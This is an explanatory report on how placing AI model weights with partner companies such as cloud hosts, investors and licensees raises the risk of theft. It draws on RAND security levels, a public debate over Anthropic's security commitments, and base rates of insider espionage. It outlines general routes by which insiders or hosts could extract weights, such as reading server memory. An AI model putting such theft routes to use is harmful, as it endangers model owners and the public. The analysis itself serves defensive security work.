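# How sharing AI model weights with partner companies raises the risk of theft

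## Model weights and the companies that hold copies of them

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers a user by running their text through billions of these numbers, and nearly everything it can do depends on their values. The company that trained the model owns it and decides who receives the weights, but anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the company's involvement.

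The owners of the leading models place copies of the weights with partners because they need more computers than they have, need investors, and want to sell to businesses that already buy from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A partner is another organisation that stores or runs the weights, or supplies services to the owner, under an agreement. Each partner brings its own employees, buildings, suppliers and software, and a thief could get in through any of them. Security specialists use the term "attack surface" for all the people, machines and connections through which a thief could reach the weights. Exfiltration means stealing the weights by moving a usable copy out of the systems where it belongs.

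### What a thief would get

A frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its time, is stored as a large file. One trillion weights take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Either size fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection would move a terabyte in a little over two hours.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, lists the large size of model weights as an advantage for defenders. Terabytes of outgoing data are easier to notice or block than a short document. The model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, is so small that an engineer could memorize it and leave with it. Size probably helps less at a hosting company that routinely loads whole models onto new machines, because a theft there can look like normal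 traffic.

Training a model costs far more than using it. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a trained model. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computers to run it, and may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

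A company cannot cancel stolen model weights as it would a stolen password, because it cannot delete a file on a machine it does not control, and the thief can easily make more copies. Whoever holds a copy can also remove the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023, and a model whose leak the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

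### Query access and the ways of sharing weights

Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. They have query access, which means they send the model requests and read its answers. Google Cloud, for example, describes its Claude service to customers as an address they send requests to, with no infrastructure to manage. Whoever runs the service can log the requests, limit them, or cut a customer off.

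Query access also carries a risk of theft. A rival can collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation, which RAND lists among the ways to steal a model. But distillation requires a great many requests, which the service's operator can see. It also produces only an approximation of the model, whereas a copy of the weights is the model itself.

In the most common form of sharing, a cloud partner runs the model for customers. The machines that answer requests must have the weights loaded, so the weights are in the partner's data centre. Sometimes the owner runs the service itself on rented machines. The partner then has a smaller role, but it still controls the building and usually the hardware. There is disagreement about whether the partner's staff count as insiders in that case.

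An investor may also negotiate rights to the model as part of a deal, though buying shares does not by itself bring a copy. Fortune (2026) reported that the backers of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with venture firms and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell cloud computing, and their investments tend to come with hosting agreements. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft and Nvidia committed to invest up to a combined $15 billion and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

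A licensee runs a copy of the model in its own facility. A government may want to do the same on an isolated network, with no connection to the internet. RAND calls this on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. The model's owner can see little of what happens to the copy, and on an isolated network it can see nothing remotely. But isolation also closes the route that most outside hackers would take.

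### Who hosts whose models

A sales page may reveal little about where a model's weights are stored, as the two versions of Claude on Google Cloud show. Customers have been able to choose between them since 22 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). Google operates the older version, which Anthropic describes in *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Anthropic operates the newer one and processes the customers' data, while Google handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic's documentation calls services of the older kind "partner-operated platforms", and on these the partner also sets the date on which a model retires. It is safe to infer that Google administers machines that hold Claude's weights. The newer service could run in Google's buildings or elsewhere, and customers could not tell which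 from their invoices.

There is less evidence about the other hosts. AlgeriaTech reported that Claude runs on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. Lena Park of the news site Forkast writes that Anthropic also has computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. That capacity could be for training, serving customers or both, and either use would put weights on the site.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies ended that exclusivity in January 2025, then revised their contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

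The terms Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 are the clearest public evidence that an investor has rights to a frontier model's weights. Microsoft (2025) said its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence. The research category excludes weights, architecture and the code that runs the models, and Microsoft kept its rights to all three.

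Microsoft's rights to unreleased models are less clear. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would get no weights for models that count as research. Yet Microsoft gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of the research property to which it keeps rights until the earlier date. That wording gives Microsoft some claim to OpenAI's internal models, though on Fortune's reading it has no claim to their weights. A public summary of the contract is not enough to settle the question, which matters because a developer's strongest models are often unreleased.

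In April 2026 Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive. Microsoft keeps the licence through 2032 and remains the primary cloud partner, but OpenAI may now serve all its products from any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Until then, Azure had been the only public cloud to offer OpenAI's most capable models natively (The Next Web, *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*). The April announcement has no separate line on weights, so their status under the current licence has to be inferred from the October text.

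Other hosts followed quickly. Amazon had already agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to a Marketing Edge account that drew on Reuters. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) described its frontier models as running on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Google had opened a private preview of OpenAI's models on 21 October. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) noted that this put them on all three major US clouds. The preview runs on dedicated Google infrastructure, but Digital Matters found that neither company had published who operates the system day to day.

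A marketplace listing is weaker evidence than any of this that a company holds a copy of a model's weights. *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'* (Haranas, 2026) also described new OpenAI offers on Oracle's marketplace, but a marketplace can sell subscriptions to software that runs elsewhere.

The arrangement between Apple and Google is the least clear. In March 2026 Jessica Lessin, Amir Efrati and Erin Woo of The Information reported that Apple had "complete access" to Google's Gemini model in Apple's own data centres, and could use it to produce smaller models for its devices. Their account of how Apple could use that access came from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* explained that this would be more useful than query access because a smaller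 model can learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers. Those computations are visible to someone who runs the weights but not through ordinary query access.

In June, Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice-president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of its models on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Gemini's frontier models. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. MacRumors reported both statements in *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*.

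These accounts are compatible. Apple could have produced the outputs by running Gemini in its own buildings or by sending requests to Google, and Federighi's denial does not rule out a version of Gemini that Google does not sell. It is therefore plausible, but unconfirmed, that Apple holds a licensed copy of Gemini. Apple did confirm that its fifth and most capable model, AFM Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, under an extension of Apple's Private Cloud Compute system. In that arrangement, Google is the partner hosting Apple's model.

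The table lists the companies that hold copies of model weights, as of early December 2026. "Confirmed" means a company in the deal has stated the fact, "reported" means it rests on press accounts, and "inferred" means it follows from other facts.

| Owner and model | Partner | Arrangement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | Google | Google runs one version for customers; Anthropic runs another that Google bills | Operators confirmed; weights on Google-run machines inferred |
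| Anthropic, Claude | Amazon | Amazon's cloud runs Claude; Amazon is also an investor | Reported by AlgeriaTech and Park; operator not established |
| Anthropic, Claude | Microsoft | Azure runs Claude; Microsoft is also an investor | Reported by the same two; operator not established |
| Anthropic, Claude | SpaceX | Computing capacity at Colossus 1 | Reported by Park; presence of weights inferred |
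| OpenAI, GPT models | Microsoft | Licence to models through 2032; Azure is the primary cloud | Rights to weights confirmed in 2025; their continuation inferred from the 2026 terms |
| OpenAI, GPT models | Amazon | Frontier models run on Bedrock | Confirmed by OpenAI; weights on Amazon's machines inferred |
| OpenAI, GPT models | Google | Private preview on dedicated Google infrastructure | Location confirmed; operator unpublished |
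| OpenAI, GPT models | US national-security agencies | OpenAI may offer them access through any cloud | Confirmed by Microsoft, as query access only |
| Google, Gemini | Apple | "Complete access" in Apple's data centres | Reported by The Information; Apple confirms only the use of outputs |
| Apple, AFM Cloud Pro | Google | Apple's largest model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Confirmed by Apple |

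Amazon, Google and Microsoft each appear to host both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models, so a serious breach at any one of them could expose the weights of two rival developers.

### RAND's scale of protection

*Securing AI Model Weights* also gave the field its common standard. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. They included a method if they found evidence of real-world use, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribing staff to military takeover. Several apply directly to partners: extra copies with weaker protection, vendors with access to information, and access that the organisation has approved.

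The authors then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
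| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3) | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Hardware that shields weights while in use; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

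RAND's security scale covers insider threats only from SL3 up. A company at SL2 doesn't claim it can stop its own employees from stealing model weights, and RAND calls insider threats one of the biggest risks at that level.

"Securing AI Model Weights" warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, and that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy however well the owner guards the rest. If an owner at security level 4 (SL4) shares its weights with a partner at SL2, the weights would then be protected only to SL2. But the paper also points out that organisations gain a good deal of protection just by using modern platforms and cloud providers. A young AI company may well be safer keeping its weights in a large cloud provider's guarded data centre than in its own. This is a reason to choose a secure host for a copy the company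 needs, but a much weaker reason to make additional copies.

Estimates of developers' security levels (SLs) come from outsiders and are rough. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Lisa Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, stressed that the companies do not publish their level. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* cites Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2 and includes a guess that OpenAI was slightly above that.

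A later essay from spring 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with partly meeting another by limiting outgoing data. It also lists several security lapses at Anthropic that spring, which suggest that the SL3 rating is too high.

A determined state could probably break in even at SL3. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of 43 controls, aims for it in 2028 or 2029. These judgements all concern the developers. RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to apply to themselves, and neither Thiergart nor *Closing the AI Security Gap* assigns a level to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Apple as holders of another company's weights.

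## Who counts as having access at a partner company

Many people at a data centre can touch the machines that run a model, but few or none of them have its owner's permission to read the weights. A public argument about Anthropic's security in November 2025 depended on this difference. The number of people with the closest access to Claude's weights was 50 to 100 under one reading of the company's policy and 2,000 to 3,000 under another.

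### Kinds of access

Authorised access is permission to read or handle the weights themselves. An owner might give it to the engineers who load a new model onto servers. The permission can be limited so that an engineer can, for example, run programs that use the weights but not copy them to another machine.

Effective access is the practical ability to reach the weights, with or without permission, and it is all a thief needs. A company can encrypt weights on disk so that only someone with the key can read them. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt them in its memory before it can answer a request, and someone who controls that computer may be able to read them there.

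Physical access means being able to touch the machine. A person who has it can attach equipment, remove parts or try to copy the contents of memory. Whether this amounts to effective access depends on their skill, the time they have and who is watching.

Query access can be very broad without exposing the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave roughly 50,000 people access to its models through platforms for collecting human feedback, and that until April 2026 it ran none of its bioweapon filters on that traffic. These people could ask for things that ordinary customers could not, but they were only sending requests to the models.

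A count of authorised users leaves out people who have no formal access to the weights but can obtain or grant it. They can add a name to the list of approved users, reset a password, issue a decryption key or tell a subordinate to open a door.

The most detailed public attempt to grade these differences is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and describes three levels of access. At the first, an outsider can only query the model. At the second, the outsider can see some of the model's internal workings or fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). The third includes the weights, the architecture and the training data.

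The authors then rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. "High" means that the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps but is not the main route. The ratings most relevant to theft are these:

| Type of access | Model theft | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Medium | Medium |
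| Reading its internals, including weights | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing its internals | Medium | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues' matrix gives controlling the servers the same rating for theft as sending queries, partly because they count distillation, which needs only queries, as theft. Their concern about infrastructure is side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from clues such as a machine's timing or power use. They also wrote the matrix for outside evaluators, who test a model under an agreement and on someone else's machines.

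A cloud host owns the machines, employs the people who repair them and writes much of the software that keeps customers apart. If it can read a server's memory, it can read the weights, and the matrix rates that as high. "Medium" is therefore too low for a host unless something stops it from reading memory. The project that produced the matrix calls its ratings indicative, and it had support from Google, which hosts other companies' models. Its ratings for credentials and lasting access apply to hosts more easily, since the project judges infrastructure access the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

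### Five hard cases

A data-centre technician has physical access but no authorisation. Technicians replace failed disks and cables, but a disk taken home would hold only encrypted data if the owner had set up encryption properly. To get the weights from a running server, a technician would have to defeat its protections without being seen by a colleague or recorded by a camera. Few could do that alone, but with a skilled accomplice and a supervisor who ignored what was happening, a technician could be the most useful member of a team trying to steal the weights.

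The administrator of a host machine is a harder case. Cloud companies divide one physical computer, the host, into several "virtual machines" that they rent to customers. In a conventional design, the host's software runs beneath the customer's and can read the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator has effective access without ever being given permission.

Some cloud providers try to remove that ability. One commenter in the November 2025 argument pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, whatever their privileges, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim. If Nitro works as described, an ordinary Amazon administrator does not have effective access. The people who write and approve changes to Nitro presumably still have some power to create such access.

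An executive may not know how to log in to a server, and may never have done so, yet still has effective access through authority over people who can log in. But each person who receives the executive's order can refuse it, report it or testify about it later. This kind of access should therefore be counted by the group of people who would have to cooperate.

A subcontractor whose authorisation has ended still has effective access if nobody has cancelled their password. Hurel and colleagues call this access persistence, and they treat it and stolen credentials as risks that make every other kind of risk worse. How bad it is depends on what the password allows, which may range from only querying a model to controlling the servers.

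Thieves who steal a supplier's login can reach the data of the companies it serves. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had taken login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that businesses had connected to their customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of data, which they searched for more credentials, including keys to Amazon cloud accounts.

Finally, a rival company might hold an encrypted copy of the weights. The rival cannot use the file without the key, but the owner cannot take the file back, and the rival could use the model if the key leaked years later. If the rival also runs the model for customers, its own machines have to decrypt the weights. Its access then depends on whether it can read the decrypted weights inside those machines, which special hardware can make harder.

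In most of these cases the person has no authorised access, so the number of authorised people is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many could take part in a theft.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), he argued that a company's weights are at most as secure as the providers that host them. "RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. His case has four premises:

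1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude's weights run in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of those companies could give its espionage team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. He objected that the company had promised more than it could deliver, but he did not call the hosting arrangement reckless. He had long thought Anthropic's security commitments were unrealistically ambitious.

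The first premise rests on the May 2025 version of the policy, in which Anthropic set out the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for models that crossed certain thresholds of dangerous capability. The company said it would make itself "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included corporate espionage teams, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and "internal employees".

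Anthropic also excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to exploit previously unknown flaws. Habryka answered that a company needs no such flaws to read the memory of a server in its own building. He added that if Amazon and Google counted as attackers of that class, too many other organisations would also count for the list to stay near ten.

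The other exception caused most of the trouble. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning insiders who have "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that ...". It never defined "insider". Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. On that reading, the exception does not cover Amazon's staff, and the promise about espionage teams applies to them in full.

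The text supports him on this point. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and covered partners in a separate clause, where it committed to documenting how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". In the policy's change log, the company still explains the exception by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That is a good reason for a small, vetted group at one company, but it gets weaker as the group grows to include the staff of three of the largest companies in the world.

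For the second premise, Habryka looked at where customers could use Claude. Amazon and Google offered it in many regions, and on the day he posted, Microsoft announced that it would host Claude too, so the weights were probably in many buildings. He had less evidence that those buildings lacked special protection. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there or physical access logs that the host could not alter, but he was guessing about private contracts.

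The third premise is that an executive who wanted the weights could use their authority to have staff make small changes to the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine while it was being set up. Habryka's argument requires this to be possible in at least one data centre.

The technical side of the argument depends most on the fourth premise. To support it, Habryka cited a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to protect a model from their own operators. Most of those measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not have them all. The paper is suggestive evidence, but Habryka allowed that Anthropic might have privately negotiated some of the measures it said the industry needed.

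In a postscript, he said he believed that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that attackers far less capable than a state could now reach Claude's weights through them. He said he was "really not confident" of this and gave no technical evidence, so it should count for little.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including cloud environments. He said it had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named, and agreed that any such exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

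This reply addresses the possible charge that Anthropic held its partners to a lower standard, but it doesn't specify what the standard required. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with a senior executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. The two replies are consistent if Anthropic applied the same standard everywhere and that standard did not cover a host's most privileged people.

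Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, openly argued that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He defended the broad meaning of "insider" with a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access pose similar security problems whoever employs them, and that protecting against them adds less than it might seem to, because a company already has selfish reasons to keep the group small and well vetted.

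Karnofsky also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. And he questioned how much harm it would do. At the capability level that ASL-3 was meant for, his main worry was a terrorist or small terrorist group using a stolen model to build a weapon. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves would deal with that threat, and that a copy in Microsoft's hands would add little to the danger.

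This is a strong reply to anyone worried about bioweapons, but a weaker defence of the policy's wording, because Anthropic itself had put corporate espionage teams on the list. Karnofsky partly accepted this, saying that he would argue for a clearer text in the next version and that the policy had probably gone into too much detail.

Karnofsky said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. Even after asking around, he did not know why the policy referred to access to "systems". He guessed that someone who could log in to the same machines without authorisation would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he was not confident.

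That clarification put the technicians and administrators back in scope. Karnofsky agreed that the attackers Anthropic had promised to resist included partner employees who could touch the machines but had no authorised access. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought the impression was probably wrong.

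By the end, Karnofsky and Habryka agreed that the promise covered these people but disagreed about the fourth premise, whether physical access is enough. The commenter who described Nitro sided with Karnofsky, arguing that a competent cloud company builds its systems so that physical access to a server doesn't give anyone its data. Habryka replied that researchers have long broken such protections once they have unlimited access to the hardware. He believed that a mildly sophisticated team could break them on a typical rack running Claude.

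Public evidence does not show which of them was right about Anthropic's actual machines. It also remained unclear whether executives at the host companies counted as authorised. Habryka inferred that Anthropic must regard the heads of those companies as authorised, which he found strange. Karnofsky objected to parts of this account without saying which, but he said that Anthropic would not dismiss a theft just because the standard did not cover the attacker.

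### What the headcounts count

Habryka and the people he had asked understood the policy to exclude 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky gave no number, but he thought that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition, and that thousands of people at partners did not have authorised access.

| Estimate | Who made it | People it covers |
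|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | Habryka and those he consulted | Anthropic's own people with access to systems that process weights |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | Habryka, on Karnofsky's broader meaning of "insider" | People at Anthropic and its partners with physical or digital access to those systems |
| Fewer outside Anthropic than inside | Karnofsky | People with authorised access to the weights |

All three estimates could be true at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 people at Anthropic and 30 at its partners had authorised access, and another 2,500 could touch or log in to the machines. Each estimate would then be right about the group it describes. The first two differ mainly because the second adds the partners' staff. The third uses a different kind of access, so it doesn't contradict the second.

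None of the estimates came from staff records, and all are incomplete. The largest includes technicians who could never extract a model on their own, and it doesn't identify which of them would want to. Habryka later gave a narrower estimate of hundreds of people with both the opportunity and the motive, then said the number might be only tens. Anyone calculating how risk grows with headcount has to choose which of these groups to count first.

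### Would a host try it?

Habryka put a 50% chance on at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft having an espionage team capable of stealing the weights. He put about a 6% chance on at least one of the three deciding within the next year that an attempt was worth the risk. Both numbers are personal guesses. The chance of a successful theft would be lower than 6%, because an attempt could fail.

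Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, thought even this estimate was far too high and put the chance that Microsoft had such a team at about zero. In an exchange that Habryka copied into the discussion, Hodak argued that getting caught would hurt Microsoft more than the theft could help it. He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives could go to prison, and the victim would be one of Microsoft's own customers.

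Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was under 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. Even at a 10% chance of detection, the theft would pay as long as exposure cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value.

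The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are invented. It also leaves out that the executive giving the order could go to prison, which is harder to recover from than a shareholder's financial loss. Habryka's better evidence was Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what he judged to be a smaller gain. That case shows that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud under pressure, but not how often.

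The guess covered the year that ended in November 2026, and it is hard to score. Habryka thought there was a 94% chance that nothing would happen, so an uneventful year would be only weak evidence against his guess. An attempt might also stay hidden, because the host keeps the logs that would reveal it.

### What Anthropic commits to now

Habryka had suggested that Anthropic fix the policy by adding an explicit exception for the big hosting companies, using a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least defining "insider". Anthropic instead rewrote the whole document in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no list of attackers that the company promises to resist, no definition of "insider" and no clause on third-party environments.

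Anthropic now promises instead to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections and to publish updates about them. It expects these protections to keep individuals and relatively small teams from causing a catastrophe with stolen weights, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. That is close to the threat Karnofsky had described. The promise that Habryka accused Anthropic of breaking no longer applies, whether or not anything changed in the data centres.

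The protections do not extend to every model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft among the measures for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that it also sold, under the less extensive ASL-2 protections. A partner that hosts several Claude models may therefore hold weights that are subject to different standards.

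Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards once AI can replace or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It says developers should then have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to withstand routine operations by leading state agencies. They should also be able to show that insiders with the fullest access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes these recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

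In that recommendation, Anthropic proposes that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, an owner could leave them out of its threat model even while their staff ran its weights. The reasoning is that a copy is less dangerous in the hands of a well-regulated rival. But that does not make the copy harder to steal, and an employee who steals for someone else is not bound by the employer's agreement.

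On a transparency page updated in July 2026, Anthropic says that two people must be involved in controlling access to its models and that it checks each user's permission. Vendors that host its data or infrastructure accept extra contract terms, including independent security audits. These measures deal mainly with authorised access and the vendor's general standards. Anthropic does not say there whether a host's technicians and administrators must pass the same two-person check, or whether they could reach a running server without asking Anthropic.

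## How often trusted employees steal or leak secrets

Estimating the risk of theft requires both the number of people with access and the annual risk per person, which is the chance that a given person causes a theft within one year. Few people have had access to the weights of a frontier model, and only for a few years, so there is no useful record of how often they steal them. The closest evidence comes from American spies, exposed government scandals and an engineer who took documents from Google.

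### Spies with security clearances

The US government grants security clearances to people it has vetted to read classified information. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 US citizens who committed espionage or a related offence. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that researches why trusted people betray that trust. She drew her cases from press accounts, books and other open sources. Most of the 209 were convicted, but she also included people who defected, died or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, if the evidence of spying was clear.

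The count includes attempts as well as successes. Of the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, the authorities stopped a quarter before they passed anything on.

Of the 209, 62 had no clearance when they began and the status of another nine is unknown, which leaves 138 who held clearances. Calculating a rate requires the total number of people with clearances, which the government recorded poorly for most of the period. *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, put it at about 4.3 million in March 1985, excluding the staff of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. By the end of 1987 it was about 3.2 million, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1989). The official count for 2012 was 4.9 million, only the third ever made, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel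 Grew in 2012*.

Roughly four million people held security clearances in any given year since 1980. Fifty people with clearances began spying in the 1980s, or 1.25 per million cleared people per year. Another 37 began between 1990 and 2015, or about 0.36 per million per year. The number of cleared people before 1980 is too uncertain to calculate a rate for earlier years.

ClearanceJobs (2021) reported that 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information in fiscal year 2019, but only 2.9 million had active access. If that proportion held throughout the period, counting only people with active access would raise the two rates to about 1.8 and 0.5 per million. The rates would be higher still if the count included only people with access to information a foreign government would pay for.

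The bigger problem is that the rates cover only spies whom the authorities caught and named. Herbig wrote that there were undoubtedly more, some known only to the government and some to nobody. Many of those she counted had spied for years. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for 20 years. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years while rising to become the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on that country. Marta Velazquez, who had recruited her, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the public did not learn of it until 2013.

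These delays may explain part of the fall after 1990, since someone who began spying in 2012 could easily have been missing from a study published in 2017. They also make the rates a lower bound, because the rates count only spies who were caught. If the authorities caught one spy in ten, the true rates would be ten times as high, but no one can tell from a list of captured spies what fraction of all spies they are.

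That fraction is probably lower for a theft of weights than for traditional spying. A career spy has to keep meeting handlers, sending messages and explaining where the money came from. About three-fifths of the known detections in Herbig's data came from surveillance or a tip, and both become more likely the longer someone spies. An engineer who copies a model once and resigns a month later leaves investigators much less evidence.

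However, Herbig's count of 138 may include a few people who never stole a secret, because the definition also covers leaks to the press, breaches of export law and work as an unregistered foreign agent. Of those who began after 1990, 22% had committed something other than classic espionage, which is the passing of controlled national-security information to a foreign government.

Of the 62 people without clearances, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, 10 relied on what they remembered from an earlier job, and 5 stole classified material outright. Nobody can memorise a trillion model weights, but an accomplice with access is as useful for stealing them as for stealing secrets.

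### Four in a million

A frequently quoted figure for the chance that an insider gives away a secret comes from a paper about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a hoax such as a faked moon landing could stay hidden. He supposed that each person in on a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident. If *N* people know, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

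φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then treated exposures as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. The chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes could not observe *p*, so he worked backwards from three secrets that did come out. He assumed that by the year of exposure, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Setting L to one half and rearranging gives

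p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | p, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest of the three in his calculations, and used it again five years later in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

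The close match between PRISM and Tuskegee is weak confirmation because it depends on two headcounts that Grimes himself thought were too high. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. For Tuskegee, he used 6,700, a recent count of officers in the whole Public Health Service, though the study chiefly concerned its much smaller venereal disease division. He chose large numbers on purpose to favor the conspirators, since a larger group makes each member seem less likely to leak.

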